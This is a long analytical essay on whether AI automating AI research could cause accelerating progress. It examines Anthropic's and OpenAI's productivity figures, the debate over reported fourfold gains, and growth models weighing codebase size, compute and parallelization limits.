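Companies have little reason to announce large runs that fail, so the published runs are probably better than typical ones. OpenAI is a partial exception because it also reported the total number of tokens used on all the problems it tried, about 300 billion. More than half went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, yet the announcement mentions only one other solution, for Euler. A list of successes can therefore leave out much of the work, although these figures don't give a failure rate because OpenAI moved agents away from the other problems before they had a full trial.

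The proof projects are a poor guide to most research because Lean checks their proofs automatically. The first Fermat proof depends on 29,511 theorems. If each had a 0.1% chance of containing an undetected error, the proof would contain about 30 errors on average, and any one of them could invalidate it. Lean prevents such errors from building up, however many agents contribute.

Some AI research has a fairly good substitute for a proof checker, such as the training time in the NanoGPT speedrun. But measurements of a model vary from run to run, and an agent can raise a benchmark score without making the model more useful. Testing a large model also takes far more time and computation than checking a proof. If 1,000 agents each test a worthless idea and 5% of the tests look successful by chance, the team gets 50 false discoveries. With 1,000,000 agents it gets 50,000, and repeating those experiments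 to check the results uses chips that could have run new experiments.

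## What AI companies report about their own research speed

Most AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker, and the most direct evidence about it comes from the companies automating it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on their own staff. Both companies have an incentive to make their products look useful, as The Next Web pointed out about an OpenAI paper on the use of its agents. The figures also measure how much the companies use AI much better than they measure how much faster their research goes.

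### Anthropic's figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the previous four years, so the whole increase came in about 18 months.

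Anthropic's estimates of its own productivity and research speed are lower. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who reported a 50% boost in productivity (Anthropic, 2025). In March 2026, it polled 130 people on its research teams about the effect of a newer model, Mythos Preview, and the median respondent reported producing four times as much as without AI. But in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

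| Measure | Compared with | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff's estimate of their productivity, August 2025 | Working without AI | 1.5 times |
| Research staff's estimate of their output, March 2026 | Working without AI | 4 times |
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 2024 | 8 times |
| Company's estimate of its research speed, August 2026 | Working without AI | Less than 2 times |

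Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure is based on the number of lines of code, regardless of quality. It also expects the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold estimate.

The fastest-changing figure is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report from Anthropic's September measurements that it rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If people would otherwise have done that 26% and now spend the time on the remaining 74%, the company gets through its work 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

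The gain could be smaller if AI mostly does extra work. Suppose people complete 74 tasks a week, as before, and agents add 26 tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. The agents' share is again 26%, but the original work goes no faster. In the 2025 survey, staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work that Claude helped with, so at least some of it is extra.

### OpenAI's figures

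By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Willison (2026) estimates from OpenAI's chart that the median researcher used almost nothing in February and about $150 worth a day in June. He guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

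Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The agents still depended on people, so this was not equivalent to quadrupling the research workforce. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

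The number of experiments per active experimenter is the closest thing to a measure of results. In August, it reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown significantly, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity.

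OpenAI researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the company's main support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they haven't moved to another channel with human helpers. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. Agents seem to be replacing some of the communication that normally adds to coordination costs as an organisation grows.

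### From more code to faster progress

More code speeds up AI progress only if it leads to more or better experiments, those experiments lead to useful findings, and the findings still work when a company combines them in one model. The difficulties of scaling a project could reduce the gain at each step. Agents might spend their time repairing one another's code, many experiments might duplicate earlier ones, and improvements that work separately might interfere with one another.

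But the gap between eight times the code and less than twice the research speed is not good evidence that code takes more effort per line as projects grow, because speeding up only the coding part of research can produce the same gap. Suppose researchers used to spend 40% of their time coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast. If their other work takes as long as before, a job that took 100 hours now takes 60 + 5 = 65 hours, a speedup of 1.54. The speedup would reach two only if researchers had spent more than 57% of their time coding. This effect, known as Amdahl's law, occurs even if each line of code takes the same effort at any scale.

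Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that coding also takes up a smaller share of researchers' time as AI speeds it up. In the example, that share falls from 40% to about 8%. Doubling the speed of coding again would then save only 2.5 of the 65 hours.

Low-value code also widens the gap. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, according to a reader who quoted him in a discussion on Redwood Research's blog. He reasoned that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

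But some of the extra work is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in their heads. The company had been putting off this work, which is the kind of maintenance that makes large codebases expensive.

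### Review, computing power and the choice of experiments

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. If review took 10% of engineers' time in 2024, reviewing eight times as much code at the same speed would take 80% of their time. This could cap the speed of research for as long as people must read all the code, but it isn't a diseconomy of scale, because each line takes no longer to review than before.

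Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code. In a test on past changes, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Those bugs had got past the company's existing checks, so catching a third of them is useful. But if eight times as much code brought eight times as many such bugs, more than five times as many as before would still get through.

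Computing power also seems scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly increased work on other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments worth running. Anthropic likewise reports far more new ideas and projects than it has the capacity to pursue. Agents that write code faster mainly lengthen the queue when experiments are already waiting for chips.

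If companies can't run everything, the choice of what to run matters more. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a list of AI research tasks from Epoch AI and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggested next step above the researcher's 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. AI can therefore help researchers avoid some mistakes, but would probably do worse than they do if it made all the decisions.

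Agents can already do better than people when given a fixed goal. Anthropic gave agents a score to improve on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. More code or more small experiments might not speed up that transfer.

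### The dispute over the fourfold gain

Anthropic first reported a fourfold productivity gain in the system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt objected that the company hadn't explained what the figure meant. He distinguished four possible meanings:

- AI helps as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
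- AI helps as much as having four times as many employees.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI did some large share of the work, such as most of the coding.

The first would be worth much more than the second, because adding employees requires extra coordination and making existing ones faster does not. The third can be true even if AI has had little effect on progress. Suppose an engineer used to finish five important tasks a week and now finishes the same five plus fifteen minor ones, all of similar length. This week's work would take four weeks without AI, but AI hasn't sped up the important work. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog similarly objected that such measures ignore how AI changes what work a company does. Anthropic partly avoided this problem in its March poll by asking about the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway.

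Greenblatt's own rough guess was that AI helped as much as having employees work 1.55 times as fast. If he came to believe the true multiplier was 4, he would expect AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4 years.

He also estimated how much such a gain would speed up AI progress. In his formula, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour speed^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If employees work four times as fast with the same supply of chips, software progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. The table shows how the result changes with the exponent on labour speed, for which he also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

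| Speed of employees | Overall progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 40 times | 2.3 times | 5.4 times | 9.2 times |

In the system card, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Under Greenblatt's formula, a gain of 5.3 times would be enough. For the formula to require 40, its exponent would have to be about 0.25, slightly below the range he considers plausible. If both sides mean the same thing by productivity, Anthropic must think that labour matters much less to progress than Greenblatt does. He suspected that the survey might instead have captured general impressions with no precise meaning.

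Anthropic's February 2026 risk report based its conclusion about automated research largely on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options.

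In May 2026, METR argued that companies should still run surveys because they are cheap and can cover questions that are otherwise very hard to study, even though they tend to show larger gains than experiments do. The developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed, so a fourfold self-estimate is weak evidence of a fourfold gain. Anthropic's later estimate of less than double seems more believable, partly because the company had little to gain from reporting a low figure.

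### What the data would look like if scaling costs were binding

Research could speed up less than expected for several reasons, and each should leave a different trace in a company's records.

| Main limit | What the records would show |
| --- | --- |
| Scaling costs | The same model needs more work per accepted change as the codebase or the number of agents grows, and agents undo or repeat more work |
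| Human review | Finished changes wait longer for approval |
| Computing power | Experiments that are ready to run wait for chips |
| Choice of experiments | Chips stay busy, but a smaller share of experiments improves the model |

Published figures give some reason to doubt that the difficulty of scaling software projects has stopped the gains from AI. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. The share of work done without close supervision also rose sharply, while engineers were adding code at a record pace. If the growing codebase were making work harder faster than the models were improving, both figures should have fallen. However, the success rate is not fully reliable, because Claude judged the sessions itself and the mix of tasks changed.

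But we can't tell from these figures whether diseconomies of scale are slowing the acceleration, because the models improved at the same time. Suppose that over six months the larger codebase raises the work per change by 20%, while a better model halves it. The company would record a 40% fall in work per change (1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6), with no sign of the diseconomy. The rise in spending at OpenAI from $150 to $600 a day is also ambiguous, since it could reflect more useful work, a more expensive model, or agents using more tokens on the same work.

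Measures of AI progress don't settle the question either. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. The eightfold rise in code per engineer has not visibly changed that rate. Limits on scaling or other constraints could have offset the gain, improvements could have become harder to find, or most of the gain could have come too recently to show up in released models.

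Anthropic's internal version of the index steepened with Mythos Preview, by a factor of 1.86 or 4.28 depending on where the break in the trend is placed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, suggests that the faster growth may be temporary if it came from using a larger model. Anthropic's clearest tests of research ability can also no longer measure improvements because the models already score near the top, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

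### The missing data

Two METR researchers who co-wrote a paper on the economics of AI-driven AI research think the most uncertain part of the process is how better models affect the pace of algorithmic progress. They argue that AI companies could release many more useful facts about it. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much AI contributes to their research, how fast algorithms become more efficient, and how far computing power, data, slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks hold progress back. They also want to know how companies divide research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running agents. Without that breakdown, it is hard to estimate how far extra labour speeds up research when the supply of chips is fixed.

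To isolate how much scale slows its work, a company would also need to record how much agent work each accepted change takes, how often agents undo or duplicate one another's work, how long changes wait for review, and how long experiments wait for chips. It could then measure the effect of codebase size fairly cheaply by giving the same model similar tasks in the 2024 and current versions of its codebase. Any increase in tokens per accepted change would measure the extra work the larger codebase requires, and using the same model would keep improvements in models from hiding it. The company could measure the effect of workforce size by giving the same project to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of the model.

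## Growth models: what it would take for software costs to stop acceleration

AI companies have not published the records that would show how much the size of their software projects slows their research. A growth model can't replace those records, but it can show how sharply a growing codebase would have to slow research to stop acceleration, and how that slowdown compares with other possible limits.

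### The Jones equation

Most analyses of an intelligence explosion adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI software, it is

(dA/dt) / A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ.

A is the quality of AI software. Researchers usually define it by efficiency, so that A doubles when a model of a given ability needs half as much computing power. The left side is the proportional growth rate of A, which represents the pace of progress. E is the combined research labour of people and AI systems, and θ is a constant.

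The parallel exponent λ accounts for duplication and coordination. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. The difficulty exponent β accounts for easy improvements running out. If β is 0.4, each doubling of the software's quality slows the same researchers' progress by a factor of 2^0.4, or 1.32.

With a fixed human workforce, progress therefore slows down. Full automation changes this because the size of the workforce then depends on the software. If AI systems become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

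pace = θ × k^λ × A^(λ−β).

The pace rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5. Each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 87% as long. If β were 0.8 instead, progress would slow, with each doubling taking 15% longer than the last.

The step from A to E is less secure when software improvements make AI systems more capable rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues point out that the derivation then needs the "potentially questionable" assumption that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to the improvement.

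Automation would also cause an initial jump in the pace of progress, whatever the value of r. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the new pace at 2 to 32 times that of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If λ is 0.6, an eightfold jump requires a workforce 32 times as large. After the jump, r determines whether progress speeds up further or gradually slows.

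### Estimates of r

When research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. If both double every year, r is 1.

Evidence from other technologies shows that β is normally positive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. They add that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) found the same for software, so a fixed human workforce would not produce acceleration. Whether r exceeds 1 after automation is harder to establish. Whitfill and Wu (2025) call Erdil and colleagues' evidence imperfect and mixed, but compatible with r above 1, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

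Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who used publication records to measure research labour in three subfields of AI. The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues get a lower return to research effort from AI companies' own inputs. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return about 1. But they also cite an estimate, covering every part of AI development, that efficiency has improved tenfold a year. With that figure, the same calculation gives a return of ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

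Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results across the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39. Chan and colleagues calculate that if software efficiency first doubled in 4.5 months, roughly its recent pace, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast and software about 370 times as efficient as at the start.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of what Brooks's law suggests, and Whitfill and Wu's model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. Steady growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β, so the data barely constrain either exponent separately. But the speed of an explosion depends on both. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is higher, at 1.5, but the pace of progress takes 31 months to rise tenfold instead of 17.

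Chan and colleagues list reasons the estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew along with research labour, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more computing power, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make the true r higher. The true r would also be higher if one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, because more capable AI systems would then add more to research than the growth model assumes.

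### Adding a cost for the size of the codebase

None of these estimates separates out the effect of the codebase. The following extension is only an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the codebase grows as A^s, so that s = 1 means software that is ten times as good needs ten times as much code. Suppose also that the effort per change grows as size^c. Each improvement then takes A^(cs) times as much effort, and the useful labour is kA / A^(cs) instead of kA. The pace becomes proportional to

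A^(λ(1−cs) − β),

which rises with A only if λ / (β + λcs) exceeds 1. This expression replaces the old r.

COCOMO II provides two values of c to try. Effort per line grows as size^0.10 with its nominal exponent of 1.10, and as size^0.226 with its worst ratings. The table assumes that s is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| c | r, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 | Months until the pace is tenfold | r, if λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 | Months until the pace is tenfold |
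| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.50 | 31 | 1.39 | 17 |
| 0.10 | 1.30 | 44 | 1.22 | 25 |
| 0.226 | 1.12 | 93 | 1.06 | 81 |
| 0.333 | 1.00 | never | 0.95 | never |

Reaching a tenfold pace takes about 40% to 50% longer with the nominal cost and years longer with the worst one, but neither stops acceleration. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, acceleration stops only when cs reaches one third. If code grows in step with software quality, that would mean a scaling exponent of 1.33, which is higher than most of the industry records support.

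The formula simplifies to 1/(new r) = 1/(old r) + cs, so acceleration stops when cs reaches 1 − 1/(old r). That threshold is 0.47 if the old r is 1.9, but only 0.17 if it is 1.2, and COCOMO II's worst value exceeds 0.17. Software costs are therefore most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion if r would be only slightly above 1 without them.

Even a cost that leaves r above 1 could, in practice, prevent progress from becoming ten times as fast. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, software must become 100,000 times as good to reach that pace. The nominal cost raises the required improvement to 14 million times, and the worst cost raises it to more than three quadrillion. Software might well reach its physical limits before improving that much.

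The illustration also exaggerates in one respect, because it assumes that a larger codebase slows all research work. Suppose that only 40% of the effort is programming at first and the rest doesn't depend on the size of the codebase. With c = 0.10, r then starts at 1.42 instead of 1.30. Programming's share of the effort slowly grows, but r is still 1.38 after a thousandfold improvement in software.

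### How fast the code grows

s matters as much as c, but there is less evidence about it. For experiment code, s is probably far below 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's basic performance by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The nanochat program, which can now match GPT-2 very cheaply, has about 8,000 lines. If code had grown in proportion to efficiency, the equivalent program in 2019 would have had about 11 lines.

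Infrastructure code could grow faster, especially if agents write more of it than they need to. The table shows the effect, again with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4.

| s | Growth of the code while software becomes 100 times as good | r, if c = 0.10 | r, if c = 0.226 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 100 times | 1.30 | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 1.22 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 1.15 | 0.89 |

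Bloated code alone would not stop acceleration at the nominal cost unless s exceeded 3.3. Code that was both bloated and badly structured could stop it at an s of about 1.5.

The effort per change could also grow much faster for agents than COCOMO II suggests. The compiler and browser projects together implied a scaling exponent of about 3, or c = 2, and with that exponent acceleration would stop even if s were only one sixth. But the two formalised proofs, of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, implied an exponent of about 0.65, which would raise r. Both comparisons are too rough to use in a forecast, and they imply effects in opposite directions.

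If r fell below 1, progress would slow only gradually, even in the worst case in the table, where r is 0.89. If automation first made progress eight times as fast as it is today, software would have to become about 17,000 times as good before the pace fell to four times today's.

### Do the estimates already include these costs?

One objection is that human researchers also had to work with growing codebases, so the historical data should already reflect their lost productivity. If human teams faced the same c and s, then dividing the growth of software quality by the growth of research effort gives λ / (β + λcs), not λ/β. The measured r of 1.39 would already be the reduced value, and adjusting it for codebase growth would count the effect twice.

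If so, only a change in the costs matters. Suppose cs was 0.05 for human teams. If it rises to 0.15 for AI agents, r falls from 1.39 to 1.22. If it falls to zero, r rises to 1.49. To stop acceleration, agents would have to raise cs by 0.28, to 0.33. A mild, steady cost, like the one in most industry records, is therefore no reason to lower the existing estimates of r.

This argument is not fully reliable, for two reasons. First, Ho and Whitfill's data come from published research, much of which probably used small programs, so the estimates may include little of what large companies spend on their infrastructure. Second, full automation would be far outside the range of the data. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked such models against growth rates of a few percent a year, far below those of an intelligence explosion.

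A cost that looks negligible today could become severe over such a range. In the earlier example, the cost of 1% of changes grows in proportion to the size of the codebase, so the average cost of a change rises by only 9% while the code grows tenfold. Researchers measuring c over that growth would get about 0.04. But c keeps rising, and reaches one third once the codebase is about 50 times its original size. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and s = 1, acceleration stops at that size, unless tools can make the increasingly expensive changes everywhere in the code at once.

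The best models lost much less of their score than weaker ones on FrontierCode's larger tasks, so c may also fall as AI improves. That never happened to the same extent with human programmers. The "already included" argument seems right as a starting point, so anyone who expects software costs to stop an explosion needs evidence that those costs will grow faster for AI systems than they did for people.

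### Computing power for experiments

Chips could be a more serious limit than code. In the models so far, extra labour raises the pace of research even if nobody adds chips, but researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for instance by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits the pace of research, however many researchers there are.

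Whitfill and Wu show how σ changes the condition for an explosion. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of the research effort must exceed β. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if improvements get easier to find over time. In that case, human researchers alone could cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

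They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, from how much computing power OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought per employee between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, and the firms bought far more of it per employee, as we would expect if they can easily replace labour with it.

But experiments also became larger. If researchers must test ideas on models nearly as big as the largest ones, the relevant input is the number of such experiments rather than computing power. When Whitfill and Wu used that input, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

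Better algorithms don't automatically remove this limit. An advance that halves the computing power needed for every training run lets a company run twice as many experiments of the old size. But if the company also uses the advance to build a better model, the experiments needed to improve that model also grow, and the company can run only as many as before. The limit would ease if AI systems got better at predicting from small experiments what will work in large models.

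The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not distort the results, but a ratio that changed over time could distort them badly, especially the second one.

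Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discussed the same problem earlier. In it, a σ of about 0.83 implies that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, this cap is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), so it is extremely sensitive to σ.

| σ | Highest possible pace, compared with today |
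| --- | --- |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.50 | 2 times |

Epoch AI, which Davidson quotes, knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other. The history of the field gives some reason to doubt that σ is close to zero, because computing power per employee has grown enormously and most of that growth would otherwise have been wasted for lack of researchers. This objection is weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which may not have grown much.

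Even a cap of 30 would leave room for a great deal of progress. Once effective research effort reached the cap, the pace would decline because improvements would keep getting harder. But before the pace fell back to today's, software could become almost 5,000 times as good if β is 0.4, though only about 30 times as good if β is 1.01.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If labour's share of the research effort is also a third, then in the intermediate case, where σ is 1, an r of 1.39 falls to 0.46 and even an r of 1.9 falls to 0.63. The nominal codebase cost reduces an r of 1.39 only to 1.22. Scarce computing power would therefore stop acceleration under assumptions that leave software costs a minor problem. It would also make software costs matter less, because wasting some labour does little harm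 when agents are waiting for chips.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. They used Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which a model gains about 0.065 points for each 1% improvement in software efficiency, so a one-point gain corresponds to an improvement of about 15%. If the return to research is 1, sustained acceleration requires each 1% improvement to raise research effort by at least 1%. A one-point gain must therefore raise research effort by at least about 15%.

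Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI had no effect on productivity at that time, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 is accurate, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly ninefold gain. Anthropic later estimated that its research goes less than twice as fast with AI, which implies a gain of less than 4.5% per point.

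The average may understate the latest gains. Anthropic's staff reported a 1.5-fold gain in August 2025 and a fourfold gain in March 2026. If the index rose at its usual 14 points a year between those dates, each point added about 13%, which is close to the threshold. The evidence is weak because the two surveys had different respondents and questions, and self-reports have been badly wrong before. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect per point to be rising.

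If codebase costs came on top of the measured return to research, they would raise the threshold slightly, from 15% to 17% at the nominal cost and to 19% at the worst COCOMO II value. Estimates of what AI adds vary much more, from 4.5% to 13%.

The loop could also strengthen and then stall. If AI makes one part of training more efficient but not another, the unimproved part comes to account for most of the cost, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. METR observed this kind of stall in the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents found cheap improvements at first but roughly stopped progressing after a few thousand dollars had been spent per run.

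Past software gains may also have depended on growth in computing power. Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so the gains from these algorithms would run out if training runs stopped growing. But companies may have found them because they were building ever larger models, and a company with a fixed supply of chips would look for different algorithms.

Two co-authors, writing for METR, call the paper's calibration "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

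### Generation time

The Jones equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to build, test and often train each new system before that system can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time. It shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, no matter how much each generation improves.

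An example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years. If no cycle can take less than three months, however, the pace of progress rises eightfold, to one doubling every three months, and stays there.

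Software costs could enter the model here as a minimum generation time. If a larger codebase takes longer to build and test, that delay caps the speed of progress, even when r is well above 1. But Chan and colleagues note that training runs can already take three months or more, so hours of software testing would make little difference unless training became much shorter.

Ord also mentions that a system's growing size or complexity might stop its improvement before it reaches any fundamental limit. In the standard equation, the difficulty of further progress always grows at the same proportional rate. If the burden of size or complexity started tiny but grew faster than the benefits of each improvement, it would not be noticeable in early data. Ord therefore warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens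 later.

He adds that progress can be dangerous without an explosion. If AI makes research ten times as fast and the pace never rises again, each year still brings a decade of progress.

### How forecasters differ

Forecasts vary widely, partly because people are predicting different events. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. These numbers don't necessarily conflict, because Clark is predicting full automation, which could arrive without a lasting acceleration if r is below 1 or chips are the main limit. METR's study is also more than a year old.

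Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate much more of AI research over the next few years, and think full automation in that time is a serious possibility. They extrapolate from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. That length doubled about every seven months at first, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete projects that take an expert several months. Like Clark's, this forecast does not cover what happens after automation.

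Forecasts can also differ because people have different abilities in mind. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities, in fields such as software and mathematics where results are easy to check, than in the broad abilities that matter most to the economy. AI could therefore become much better at improving its own algorithms while still progressing slowly in fields where results are harder to check.

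## Limits on how much research can be done in parallel

The Jones equation is implausible for very large workforces. It assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are, so if λ is 0.6, a workforce three trillion times as large could make a year's progress in one second. This error matters only if it appears at workforce sizes that automation could reach. Trammell (2026) argues that it might in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

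Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, criticises the kind of model used in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argued that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. He points out that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery have produced only one. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

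Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. If they had an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. He calls such tools and methods parallelization technology. Effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the technology for using them in parallel.

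### Full explosion, slower explosion or ordinary growth

A simplified version of this rule fits into the Jones equation. Let P be the largest workforce that can work productively at one time. The pace of progress is then

pace = θ × A^(−β) × (the smaller of E and P)^λ.

Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, the quality of AI software. Suppose P grows as A^p. Once the workforce exceeds P, the pace is proportional to A^(λp − β), so progress accelerates only if p is greater than β/λ, which equals 1/r. The table assumes that λ is 0.6, β is 0.4, the workforce has already reached P, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

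| p | Outcome | Months until the pace is tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or more | The standard result: a full explosion | 31 |
| 0.8 | A slower explosion | 75 |
| 0.67 | Steady exponential growth | never |
| 0.5 | Progress gradually slows | never |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. In the steady case, automation can still raise the pace once, but the pace doesn't keep rising.

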